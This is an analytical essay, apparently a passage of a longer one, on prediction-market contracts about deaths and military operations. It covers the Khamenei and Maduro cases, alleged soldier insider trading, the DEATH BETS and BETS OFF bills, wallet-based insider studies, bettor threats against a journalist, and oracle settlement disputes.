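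In 2013 an anonymous programmer opened a website called Assassination Market, where the largest pool, on the death of Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, reached about $75,000 in bitcoin. In July 2018, within weeks of the launch of Augur, a prediction market that ran as software on the Ethereum blockchain, users listed contracts on whether Donald Trump, Warren Buffett and other famous people would die by the end of the year. No company could delist the contracts, but very few people traded them.

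No public evidence links any killing to these or any other prediction markets. That is only mildly reassuring, since until 2026 prediction markets were too small to tempt anyone to kill, and a killer who had placed such a bet would hide it. The US and Israeli governments had their own reasons to kill Khamenei, unrelated to the few hundred thousand dollars bet on Polymarket. The trades that looked like they were made with advance knowledge of the strikes raise a separate problem, insider trading.

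The incentive condition from the first section, n(q' − q) > c, explains why a guarded leader is a poor target for a bounty. Suppose a plotter holds a million "yes" contracts bought at 5 cents each. An outsider with no access to Khamenei might raise the chance of his death by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth $100. A bodyguard might raise it to 50%, for an expected profit of $450,000, ignoring the likelihood that he would be executed. Governments already offer much more. In 2003 the United States paid $30 million to the informant who revealed the hiding place of Saddam Hussein's sons, whom American troops then killed. Large rewards for betraying powerful people can therefore work, but a bodyguard willing to accept one could get more from a government than from a prediction market.

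The condition is much easier to meet for people without bodyguards. Hired killers have worked for a few thousand dollars, and local judges, journalists and witnesses walk to work unprotected. A market on such a person's death would also give the public almost no useful information, so the case against listing it is very strong even if only a few people would trade.

Officials can also meet the condition easily when they only have to move a date. Responsible Statecraft's *Prediction markets are a national security threat* warns that officials might change the timing of a military operation to win a bet.

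### Life insurance and the Act of 1774

Life insurance also pays when somebody dies, and the law has long dealt with it. In eighteenth-century London, anyone could take out a policy on a stranger. Underwriters quoted prices on whether King George II would return alive from battle in 1743, and people also bet on the lives of politicians and prisoners.

Parliament stopped this with the Life Assurance Act of 1774, which described it as "a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act voided any insurance on a life or other event in which the buyer had no interest. Lawyers call this an insurable interest, meaning the buyer would lose something the law recognises if the person died. A wife has one in her husband's life, and a lender has one in a borrower's life, up to the amount of the debt. The Act also required the policy to name the people it was for and limited the payout to the value of their interest.

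A rule like the 1774 Act's would work well for hedging. A shipping firm that would lose $50,000 if a strait closed could insure up to that amount, and a trader who would lose nothing could not buy at all. The rule would also end the market's use as a source of forecasts, because most of the people who move prices have nothing to hedge.

The life insurance analogy supports limits on size better than the claim that strangers are the main danger. Parliament's stated complaint in 1774 was about gambling, not murder, so it was closer to repugnance than to a concern about perverse incentives. US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made the incentive argument in 1911, writing that insurance on a stranger's life creates "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". But in the same case the court allowed people to sell their own policies to strangers, and investors now legally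 hold many such policies. People who murdered for insurance money have often been relatives, who had an insurable interest and could reach the victim. The English doctor William Palmer collected £13,000 in insurance when his wife died in 1854, and was hanged two years later for poisoning a friend.

The analogy fails for a head of state in two ways. First, almost no trader can influence a supreme leader's death, because he will probably die of old age or in an attack that a government orders, so q' − q is close to zero for nearly every trader. Second, millions of people have a real stake in his death, although the law gives them no insurable interest in him. Few people outside a private citizen's family need to know when that citizen will die, but an Iranian exporter could lose a business in the fighting after a leader's death. These differences make a leader's death safer to bet on and more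 useful to forecast, but they do not help the relatives who see people cheering for it.

### The bills in Congress

The Khamenei contracts gave Congress an example of betting on a death. On 10 March, ten days after the strikes, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Discouraging Exploitative Assassination, Tragedy, and Harm Betting in Event Trading Systems Act, or DEATH BETS Act. Representative Mike Levin introduced a companion bill in the House. The first version, the U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026), would have barred exchanges registered with the CFTC from offering any contract that even mentioned terrorism, assassination, war or a person's death, or that could be construed as "correlating closely" with a death.

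The Senate passed a narrower version by voice vote on 19 November. Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026) describes its two prohibitions:

- contracts that expressly reference terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule
- contracts that, when listed, people would reasonably expect to settle mainly on an individual's death

The Senate also added a clause saying that the bill does not change the law on other event contracts, including those on gaming (Standard-Examiner, *Sen. Curtis applauds Senate passage of bills*, 2026). The bill is the first aimed at prediction markets to pass either chamber, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026). If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

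The second prohibition would probably cover the Khamenei contracts, since in January 2026 most people would have expected an 86-year-old supreme leader to leave office by dying. Kalshi could argue that its contract did not settle on death, because a death would only pay holders the last price, and the bill's wording leaves some room for that argument. The bill would also not cover the contract on a defence minister's departure, since ministers usually resign.

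The first prohibition depends on a contract's wording, which is a weakness. An exchange could avoid the word "war" by asking whether one army will hold a named town by June, but a harmless contract on whether Congress will vote on a war-powers resolution expressly references war. The test in the CFTC's December rule is better because it is based on what the payout depends on. However, the rule lets the CFTC make exceptions, which the bill would no longer allow.

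The bill also seems not to cover some of its sponsor's own examples. On the Senate floor, Schiff cited a Polymarket bet on whether NASA's Artemis II mission would explode and another on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. A contract that settles on an explosion need not mention a death. Levin's office had listed the Myrnohrad contract among those on offshore exchanges, which neither the bill nor the Special Rule covers.

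U.S. Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar, both Democrats, tried to close that gap in March with a broader bill, the *BETS OFF Act*. It would make it unlawful to place, accept or facilitate a bet on terrorism, assassination or war. It would also ban bets on government actions, events whose outcome one person completely controls, and events whose outcome anyone knows in advance, unless the event is mainly financial, commercial or economic. The bill works through the laws on illegal gambling, so the authorities could cut off payments to offshore sites and prosecute people in the United States who run or promote them (Sen. Murphy's office, in *Murphy, Casar Introduce Bicameral Bill to Ban Prediction Markets*). Neither chamber has passed it.

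*BETS OFF Act*, from Rep. Ansari's office, gives the Khamenei contracts as an example of what the bill would ban. The document counts his leaving office as a government action, which makes sense for a dismissal or an air strike but is strained for a heart attack. The bill would also ban bets on the Academy Awards, because somebody knows the winners early. It has a sensible exception for insurance if the policyholder has a lawful insurable interest, which preserves the principle of 1774. But it has no such exception for a firm that hedges with an event contract.

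### Unpaid forecasts of a death

Neither bill would restrict unpaid forecasting. The DEATH BETS Act covers contracts on registered exchanges, and the BETS OFF Act defines a wager as staking something of value.

Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast without staking money, asks question writers to respect the privacy of people who are not public figures and to avoid questions that would give somebody a reason to change the answer by doing something illegal or harmful. Taken strictly, the second guideline would exclude any question about how long a leader will stay in office, since an assassin could change the answer. Metaculus has nevertheless asked how long Vladimir Putin will remain president of Russia.

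Metaculus is right to enforce its policy less strictly than the wording suggests. The incentive condition fails when forecasters have no money at stake, however little the killing would cost, and the small prizes in some tournaments hardly change that. A site where forecasters stake no money can therefore ask whether a supreme leader will be gone by June for any reason, death included. Aid agencies and oil importers care about that question, and Kalshi's terms ruled it out.

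Publishing a forecast can still do harm. A high published chance that an ailing ruler will die within weeks might lead rivals to make an early bid for power. For someone who holds no power, the harm is more personal. A family could find a stranger's estimate online of whether their mother will live until Christmas. Metaculus's privacy guideline protects against that better than any rule about betting.

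## Bets on secret military operations: Venezuela, Israel and Iran

Someone who knows the date of a raid can profit by betting on it, even with no power over the raid itself. Prosecutors in the United States and Israel have accused military personnel of doing this with the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Traders also placed suspiciously well-timed bets on the strikes that killed Khamenei in February 2026, though the public evidence in that case is mostly trading data.

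### The Maduro raid

In April 2026, the Justice Department set out its case against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, in *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. Prosecutors say he began work on the operation to capture Maduro around 8 December 2025, opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and then staked $33,034 on about 13 bets. He bet "yes" each time, on contracts such as whether Maduro would be out of power, or US forces would be in Venezuela, by 31 January. American troops seized Maduro in Caracas before dawn on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881.

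Van Dyke put most of the money on one contract, which paid out if Maduro was out by 31 January. The CFTC sued him on the day the indictment became public, alleging that he bought more than 436,000 "yes" contracts and made more than $404,000 on them, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And CFTC Charge U.S. Soldier For Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (2026). Each winning contract pays $1, so he paid about $32,000 in total, or roughly 7 cents per contract. That price implied about a 7% chance that Maduro would be out by the deadline. The people on the other side of his trades lost what he won.

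According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), he had reached Polymarket's offshore exchange through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Prosecutors say that he withdrew most of the winnings on the day of the raid and sent them through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. They also say that on 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming to have lost access to his email. Polymarket says it had flagged his trading to the authorities.

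Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. He faces three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. He also faces one count of wire fraud, with a maximum of 20 years. Two of the commodities counts rely on the "Eddie Murphy rule", named after the star of *Trading Places*, a 1983 comedy about a stolen government crop report. The rule forbids federal employees to trade for personal gain on non-public information from their jobs, and forbids anyone to trade on information misappropriated from a federal agency. According to the law firm Skadden, neither the Justice Department nor the CFTC had used it before.

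The commodities counts apply only if the bets were "swaps", a legal category that includes contracts whose payment depends on an event with a potential economic consequence. Van Dyke's lawyers say they were "geopolitical bets" outside the CFTC's authority, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC's First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*. Judge Margaret Garnett left the question for the trial, and the answer could decide three of the five charges. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rulings. The wording seems to favor the prosecutors, since the fall of an oil exporter's president plainly has economic consequences. If they lose on this point and other courts adopt the reasoning, the CFTC will have little legal basis for acting against insiders who bet on wars.

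The defence also argues that "all of this information was out there". The 7-cent price is weak evidence against that, because other traders had the same public information and most of them thought the event unlikely. But some traders always disagree with the majority, so the price can't establish what one man knew or why he bought. His lawyers have also suggested that the army's policy on such bets was unclear at the time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*.

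Van Dyke's lawyers also argue that he never told anyone about the raid. Garnett has ruled that they can't present compliance with the secrecy agreements as a defence to insider trading. Those agreements covered revealing information "by writing, words, conduct, or otherwise", and buying 436,000 contracts on a public ledger is conduct that other people can learn from.

The charges concern what Van Dyke knew, but a position that large also creates a perverse incentive. A planner who stands to lose $400,000 if a raid slips into February has a reason to keep quiet about bad weather or a flaw in the plan. Prosecutors have not accused Van Dyke of influencing the date.

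### The Israeli reservist

Israeli prosecutors charged an air force reservist and a civilian friend on 12 February 2026. JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet* summarises the indictment. The two allegedly agreed that the reservist, an officer, would pass on the timing of attacks, the friend would bet, and they would split the profits. Before Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the officer allegedly left a secret briefing at an air force base, told the friend to expect the attack overnight and recommended a bigger bet. Three bets earned them $128,432, $17,704 and $6,195, a total of $152,331.

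The friend also shared the messages with five other people on WhatsApp, warning that they would all go to jail if the secret spread. By the time of the attack, at least six people without clearance knew of it, and anyone watching Polymarket could have seen the bets. When reports of suspicious betting appeared the following January, the pair began deleting their messages.

They face charges of serious security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice. The officer has left the service, and the state wants to confiscate the proceeds. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that the authorities had arrested several other people. In August they arrested another air force officer over bets on strikes in Iran and Yemen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*. The Yeshiva World's *BETTING SCANDAL* describes what seems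 to be the same case and says that the officer, a major, would probably be charged with breach of trust after a hearing. An officer in a similar case in May claimed that the "entire" air force was gambling, but a suspect has an obvious reason to say so.

According to the indictment, the leak could have endangered aircrews. The Israeli military says no operational harm occurred, according to CTech's *Israelis indicted over Polymarket betting using classified military intel*. Both can be true if Iran wasn't watching the market or didn't act on what it saw.

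### The strikes on Iran in February 2026

A week before the February strikes, Polymarket traders priced a strike by the end of the month at 20 cents on the dollar. Anyone who knew the date could have turned $10,000 into $50,000. In May, CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* reported that a firm had found a group of accounts that won 98% of their bets on the war. CBS put total Polymarket betting on military decisions and outcomes at more than $1 billion for the year so far.

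NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026) summarizes an August *Wall Street Journal* report that US authorities were preparing to charge a second serviceman, who had allegedly made more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on American action against Iran and Venezuela. Until such a case reaches court, the main evidence about February comes from researchers who search Polymarket's public ledger for signs of insider trading.

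### What the wallet studies can show

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a group of academics and investigators who campaign for anti-corruption reform, has published the largest such studies. Polymarket's offshore exchange records every trade on a blockchain under a wallet address, not a person's name. The collective looked for long shots, which it defines as one wallet staking at least $2,500 within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, published in August 2026, covers all markets settled up to 5 May 2026 and identifies 78,496 long shots from 12,355 wallets.

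The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* flagged 556 wallets as likely insiders and called them "Orcas", after the way killer whales hunt selectively. A wallet qualified if it bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of its long shots. Of these wallets, 152 were active in military markets. They won 97.2% of their long shots on average and made about $8 million together, according to Douglas Gillison of Reuters.

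The 97.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it results from how the researchers chose the wallets. Suppose 1,000 newcomers each place one bet at 20 cents, and none has inside information. About 200 will win and so have a perfect record. Keeping only the wallets that won at least 75% of their bets would remove the 800 losers and make the remaining 200 look like excellent forecasters. The same caution applies to CBS's 98% if the firm picked its accounts by their success.

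Selection also affects other signs. More than half of the Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account, which the collective treats as a possible sign that they joined to bet on secret information. But a wallet with one bet is much more likely to have a perfect record than a wallet with fifty, and more likely to be new. The useful comparison would be with new wallets that placed one large bet on a military long shot and lost.

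The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's earlier report, *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), comes closer to this because it counts losing bets too. It covers markets settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Long shots, which cost 35 cents or less, won 14% of the time across all markets and 52% of the time in military and defence markets. If the prices had been right, at most about 35% should have won. This is much better evidence than the record of the Orcas, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the 52% win rate if the bets were independent.

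But a single strike can settle several contracts at once and turn dozens of long shots into winners, so the 52% success rate may come from a few events. Traders could simply have underestimated how willing the American and Israeli governments were to attack, as they underestimated Donald Trump's chances in the 2024 election, when many long shots also won. Copycats inflate the figure further, since each bet that copies an insider's winning bet counts as another success.

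The timing evidence has a similar weakness. In five of the six two-hour periods before military markets closed, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones. But the collective counted back from when Polymarket resolved the contract, which comes after the event. A trader who saw the first videos of explosions and bought before the price caught up would look the same as an insider in this analysis.

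The researchers also used elections as a baseline, because hardly anyone can have secret knowledge of how millions of people will vote. About 11% of the wallets that bet on long shots in elections and similar markets won at least 90% of those bets. In markets decided by institutions such as armies and central banks, 18% did. If the 11% measures luck, then luck explains about 11 of every 18 near-perfect records in the second group, and the other seven need another explanation. This estimate is rough because the number of bets per wallet and their prices may differ between the two groups, but it suggests that many people with near-perfect records were lucky.

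The method can also miss insiders. The 152 flagged military wallets do not include Van Dyke's, because he built his position too slowly to fit the profile. He is the best-documented suspect and allegedly made about $400,000, compared with an average of about $53,000 for the flagged military wallets.

Insiders are also much harder to identify before an event than afterwards, when everyone knows who won. That fits Fan and colleagues' finding that tracking large, new or well-timed accounts did not improve on the price alone.

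These studies can therefore support an estimate that insiders trade on military markets and give investigators accounts to look at first, but they can't establish that a particular wallet belongs to someone with secret information. For that, investigators need the person's name, evidence that they had access to the information, and ideally a message like the one the Israeli officer allegedly sent after the briefing.

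### The same trade informs the public and the enemy

The 58% price before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, often cited as a success for prediction markets, may also have reflected a leak. The United States had tried hard to hide the operation, sending decoy bombers in one direction while stealth aircraft flew in another, and there was no visible build-up in the region immediately beforehand. Yet traders on Polymarket placed 19 long-shot bets, worth $164,292 in total, that a strike would come by Saturday, Sunday or Monday. They placed most of these bets in the last hours before the bombs fell on Saturday evening, when prices also jumped. The winning long shots came from eight wallets and made $1.8 million.

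Four of the eight bought almost only winning contracts and held nearly all of them until settlement. Traders who are guessing usually sell some contracts when the price rises to lock in a profit, which traders who know the answer have no reason to do. By contrast, the contracts for a strike by Thursday or Friday, which settled as "no", attracted only one long-shot bet. None of this proves that the eight had secret information, since Israel had been bombing Iran for a week and many people expected the Americans to join in.

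Other traders seem to have noticed these bets. Gillison reports that after an Orca bet on American action a few hours before those strikes, an automated account bet $200,000 on the same outcome and another large trader bet $100,000. Similar bets before the February 2026 strikes also seemed to draw in traders new to those contracts. The large traders may have been reacting to the same news instead of to the first bet, since we can't tell from the order of the trades why anyone made them. But the ledger is public and bots already watch it, so an intelligence service could too.

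Suppose an air-defence commander thinks there is a 2% chance of an attack tonight, then sees a new account buy heavily on "yes". Suppose also that such buying precedes 60% of attacks but occurs on only 5% of quiet nights. Over 1,000 nights, it would appear on 12 of the 20 nights with an attack and 49 of the 980 without one. The chance of an attack, given the buying, is therefore 12/61, or about 20%. The commander would still think an attack unlikely, but might well move the aircraft and wake the crews.

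Anyone else who looks at the market learns as much from it as the commander does. People run prediction markets to collect information from those who have it, but the people who know most about a raid have promised to keep it secret. Hanson has long defended insider trading in prediction markets, arguing that it makes prices more accurate. This is a reasonable trade-off for a question about next year's printer sales, since the company loses a little privacy and gains a better forecast. But any improvement in the public forecast of a raid also improves the enemy's forecast.

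An insider can avoid warning the enemy by buying slowly enough not to move the price much. Van Dyke allegedly did this, and the price was still low when the raid succeeded. But the public then learns almost nothing from the price, while the insider takes money from the other traders. Those traders may stay away, which would reduce trading and make prices less accurate on questions that don't involve secrets.

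No public evidence shows that any government has changed its defences because of a price on Polymarket. The commander in the example would also have to consider that an attacker could buy contracts to mislead the defenders. That possibility may reduce the danger, but a military planner can hardly count on it.

### Whether a warning could save civilians

Defenders of these markets can reply that a warning reaches civilians as well as soldiers. Someone who lived next door to an Iranian general in June 2025 had good reason to want to know what the Israeli reservist knew. A 20% chance of an attack tonight is reason enough to take the children to a relative's house. And if trading on a market revealed an army's plans to invade a peaceful neighbour, most people outside that army would be glad. For much the same reason, the American and British governments published intelligence in early 2022 on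 Russia's plans to invade Ukraine.

This is a serious argument, and the best one for leaving the contracts open, but bettors' interests conflict with giving a warning. Bettors who hold "yes" contracts lose money if the warning leads the attackers to call off the operation. Before buying, bettors want the price to stay low, so they have good reason to trade quietly and late. A soldier who wants to save civilians can instead call a journalist, which carries the same legal risk but gives people an explanation with the warning.

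The alarm may also reach intelligence services before the civilians at risk, because a service can watch every new Polymarket account all day and a family in Tehran or Caracas probably won't. Most of the alarms would be false, as they were in Fan and colleagues' study, and a family can't leave home every week, even if a military can easily put its crews on alert that often. Public warnings also work better when governments and armies issue them, because they can say which district to leave and by when.

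The argument for allowing these markets seems strongest for slow-moving dangers, such as an invasion in the next few months, because people have time to use the warning and the price reflects a lot of public information. It is weakest in the hours before a raid, when insiders have the greatest advantage.

### Remedies

Criminal law is the most obvious remedy, and Van Dyke's trial will test whether existing law is adequate. The Eddie Murphy rule covers US federal employees and information from US agencies, so it would not obviously apply to a Russian or Israeli officer who bet on Polymarket. It is also legal to see an insider's bet on the ledger and trade on it. Investigations take months, and the collective found that many wallets send their money through addresses that pool the funds of many users, so only a subpoena can identify the owner. Trials also make it harder to keep secrets. Inquisitr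 reports that members of Van Dyke's unit will probably testify in disguise and under pseudonyms.

Punishment can deter people only if it seems likely, and it comes after the price has moved. The collective flagged 152 military wallets, and although some belong to lucky outsiders, prosecutors have publicly charged far fewer people than that.

Identity checks would make investigations faster. Kalshi already requires government identification and, according to *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026), also checks where people work before they can trade in selected markets. The collective wants Polymarket's offshore exchange to identify all its users, or at least to withhold payment on suspicious bets until it knows who placed them. Withholding payment is a good idea because it removes the reward without requiring a conviction, though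 it would also delay payouts to honest winners. Neither measure would have stopped the Israeli pair, because the friend placing the bets had no clearance and no military job.

Governments could close some of that gap by requiring people with clearances to declare any prediction-market accounts and forbidding them to trade on military or diplomatic events. Prosecutors would then need to prove only that a soldier had an undeclared account, which is much easier than proving what the soldier knew and when. With a clear rule, future defendants could also not claim that nobody had told them. The Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, a bill in Congress, would partly do this by barring federal officials and staff from trading on government actions when they hold non-public information, but prosecutors would still have to prove what they knew. People who are already breaking a secrecy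 agreement may also lie on a disclosure form.

Position limits reduce how much an insider can make. Under a $500 cap like the Iowa markets', an insider buying at 7 cents would have made about $6,600 on Maduro's capture instead of $404,000. A cap also limits how far a single leak can push the price. It works only with identity checks, since otherwise the insider can open 60 accounts.

Exchanges could do more by changing the deadlines. The collective compared 56 Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, using average prices in the first half of each contract's life:

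| Period the contract covers | Number of contracts | Average "yes" price | Profit on a winning $1,000 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named day | 34 | 10 cents | $9,000 |
| More than a day, up to a week | 8 | 25 cents | $3,000 |
| Longer than a week | 14 | 43 cents | $1,325 |

An insider who knows the exact day of an attack gains most from a contract on that day. A week before the February strikes on Iran, $1,000 on a strike by 28 February would have made $4,000, while $1,000 on a strike by the end of the year would have made only $333. Fan and colleagues found that prices carry hardly any information about timing, so the public would lose little if exchanges dropped the short contracts. This looks like the best trade-off among the remedies short of a ban, but it wouldn't remove the problem, since the price of a year-long contract can also jump on the eve of an attack.

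An exchange could address the leak directly by hiding trades and prices for a few days, so that neither copycats nor foreign intelligence services could react in time. But people need a price to trade against, and Hanson's hidden prices for terrorism futures had the same problem. An exchange could instead collect sealed bids once a day and release the results later. That would make the market slower and less attractive. Nobody outside it would get a warning, so exchanges could no longer defend these markets as a way to save civilians. A blockchain that publishes every trade as it happens would need a redesign to delay publication. The intelligence agencies' classified market was a more extreme version of delayed publication.

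The collective concludes that only outright bans on the most vulnerable markets will be enough. The CFTC's new rule would not cover most of the suspicious bets, because they were placed on Polymarket's offshore exchange, though the BETS OFF Act might. Insiders could still trade elsewhere, such as in oil futures and the shares of arms manufacturers. But those trades pay much less for knowing the exact day of an operation, and they are harder to read as a signal that a particular raid is coming.

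A ban would also deprive the public of the market's forecast. For a strike within the next few days, that forecast is either poor, or good because somebody has leaked information, so there is a strong case for giving it up. The case is weaker for a contract on whether two countries will be at war by the end of next year, though tournament evidence suggests that unpaid forecasters would predict this about as well as the market.

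## Pressure on prices and on war reporting

People who bet on a war without inside knowledge can still try to cheat. They can pressure whoever supplies the facts that settle the contract, as bettors did to an Israeli reporter in March 2026. They can also trade to move the price and make the danger look greater or smaller than it is.

### One sentence about a missile

During an Iranian missile attack on 10 March 2026, something exploded in a forest about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, a city west of Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, wrote in a short post that a missile had hit open ground and hurt nobody. Five days later, a stranger gave him 90 minutes to change the post. He describes that week in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026).

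Polymarket had a contract that paid "yes" if Iran hit Israel with a drone, missile or air strike on a specified day. Anything Israel intercepted did not count, even if the wreckage landed in Israel and did damage. "No" would also win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, according to *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

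The payout therefore depended on whether a warhead or debris from an intercepted missile had landed in the forest. Hardly anyone besides the bettors had a reason to find out. The Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strikes, and one person who wrote to Fabian claimed that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their own reports. This left Fabian's sentence as some of the best public evidence for "yes". He stood by it because the footage showed a blast far too big for a fragment, and because the military had told him it was a warhead. When the Post asked on 16 March, a military spokesperson had nothing to add.

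About $200,000 was at stake when 10 March ended. Polymarket kept the contract open while people argued about the blast, and bettors put in another $7 million. One trader stood to win $1.6 million on "yes", and two others about $400,000 each on "no". The late bets gave the public no useful forecast, since the missile had already landed. If Polymarket had stopped trading at midnight, far less money would have depended on Fabian's post.

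Fabian first received polite emails asking for a correction. Then somebody forged a reply in which Fabian agreed that Israel had intercepted the missile, and people shared it on X. A journalist at another outlet asked him to make the change as a favour to an acquaintance, who turned out to have bet on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings. Finally, a man calling himself Haim wrote on WhatsApp that he stood to lose $900,000 and would spend as much to "finish" Fabian, and gave details about Fabian's parents and siblings. Fabian went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities.

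The Post saw some of the messages, and Polymarket's bans support Fabian's account that bettors sent them. Nobody has publicly identified Haim or shown that he had $900,000 at stake. The "no" side could still be right about the debris, though Fabian's evidence is better than theirs.

The incentive condition from the first section applies to reports as well as to events. Suppose a trader holds a million "no" contracts and thinks a correction would raise the chance of "no" from 10% to 30%. The correction would add $200,000 to the value of the contracts, and the trader's only risk in sending a threat is arrest. Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else, but expected the bettors to come back with more demands. A reporter with less support from an editor might have given in.

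### The map of Myrnohrad

Four months earlier, a false report had apparently settled a contract. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, publishes an interactive map of the front in Ukraine. Polymarket's contracts on the war often named this map as the main source for settlement, with a map by the Ukrainian project DeepState as a backup, according to CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*. In November 2025 Polymarket had about 100 contracts on the war, with nearly $97 million in trading.

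One of them paid "yes" bettors if Russia captured the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Most observers thought this very unlikely, and Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the possible profit at up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents. Just before settlement, somebody edited ISW's map to show Russian control of a key intersection. Polymarket paid the "yes" side. By the next morning the advance no longer appeared on the map, and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town.

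ISW has confirmed part of this. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), it apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" made on the night of 15 to 16 November, Washington time, but didn't mention betting. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the edit earlier, just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was before dawn in Washington. One of the two may be mistaken.

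The motive for the edit is still only alleged. On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its website, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him. No public evidence shows that he made the edit, placed a bet or took money from anyone who did. The timing and the long odds make an innocent explanation hard to believe, but they don't show who was responsible. Traders are also suspicious of an earlier ISW map, which showed Russian forces holding a railway in Kupiansk just before another contract settled. The evidence there is much weaker, because the only oddity is that two rival maps disagreed, which is common when a front is moving.

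ISW told 404 Media that it objects to people using its maps to settle bets and does not consent to it. Meduza (2025) reports that DeepState also complained when its map appeared on Polyglobe, a betting-related site, whose makers apologised and took it down. But anyone can read a public map, so neither organisation can stop bettors from relying on it. ISW has started marking its map as provisional while staff are editing it. If Polymarket had settled only on a finalised map, or on one that showed the same result for several days, this edit would have earned bettors nothing.

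Lawmakers, soldiers and newspapers also use the map. A false advance that stayed on it for a few hours probably misled few of them, but they now have to wonder whether someone at their source has bet on the front line. The CFTC's new test weighs against contracts that are hard to settle honestly, but it doesn't apply to Polymarket's offshore exchange.

### Who decided that the war with Iran was over

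Polymarket's biggest war dispute arose without forgery or threats. It was over contracts on whether the United States and Iran would agree a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. People had traded more than $345 million of them by 15 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The amount at stake was smaller, since that total counts a contract each time it changes hands.

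An agreement counted only if it stated that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. Temporary agreements did not qualify. On 14 June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding that declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed them to reach a final agreement within 60 days. Three days later President Trump said it was only a memorandum and that the United States would go back to bombing if he didn't like it, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

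Polymarket doesn't judge such disputes itself. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If the dispute persists, holders of the cryptocurrency of UMA, a separate project, vote on it, with one vote per token. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners.

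*SoK* (2025) points out that the penalty, which is meant to make people vote for the truth, rewards them for voting with the majority. The majority usually votes for the truth, because it is the obvious answer for strangers to agree on. But a group that controls most of the tokens can vote for a false outcome and collect the reward. The main cost to the group is that its tokens may lose value if people stop trusting the system. In 2025 the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes, and the top 13 held more than 65%, enough to decide a vote.

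The voters may also have bets of their own. A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. That voter may have held very few tokens, so bettors didn't necessarily decide a fifth of disputes. But the figure misses anyone who bets from a wallet that nobody has connected to the one they vote from.

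In the Iran case the "yes" side won. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, calculated that seven of the 565 voters had 50.3% of the voting power and all chose "yes", and that at least three wallets had both bet on "yes" and voted for it (Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*). But The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power backed "yes", so about 98% of the voting power outside those seven did too. Smaller voters might have followed the large ones to avoid the penalty, but the result can be explained without a bloc of self-interested bettors.

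The ruling is also defensible because the memorandum used the word "permanent". The losing traders have a better case about the date. The contract for 15 June required an official signing or clear public confirmation by both governments, but Trump did not sign until 17 June. Supporters of "yes" could reply that he had already declared the deal complete and that Iran's security council had confirmed it.

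The dispute did more damage to the price's usefulness as a forecast. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*, notes that trading continues during a dispute, so people can bet on how the token holders will vote. A shipping firm that checked the price in mid-June to learn whether the war had ended would have seen the odds that token holders would accept a particular document. The two sides in the war were still attacking each other when Ynet reported the losing bettors' complaints.

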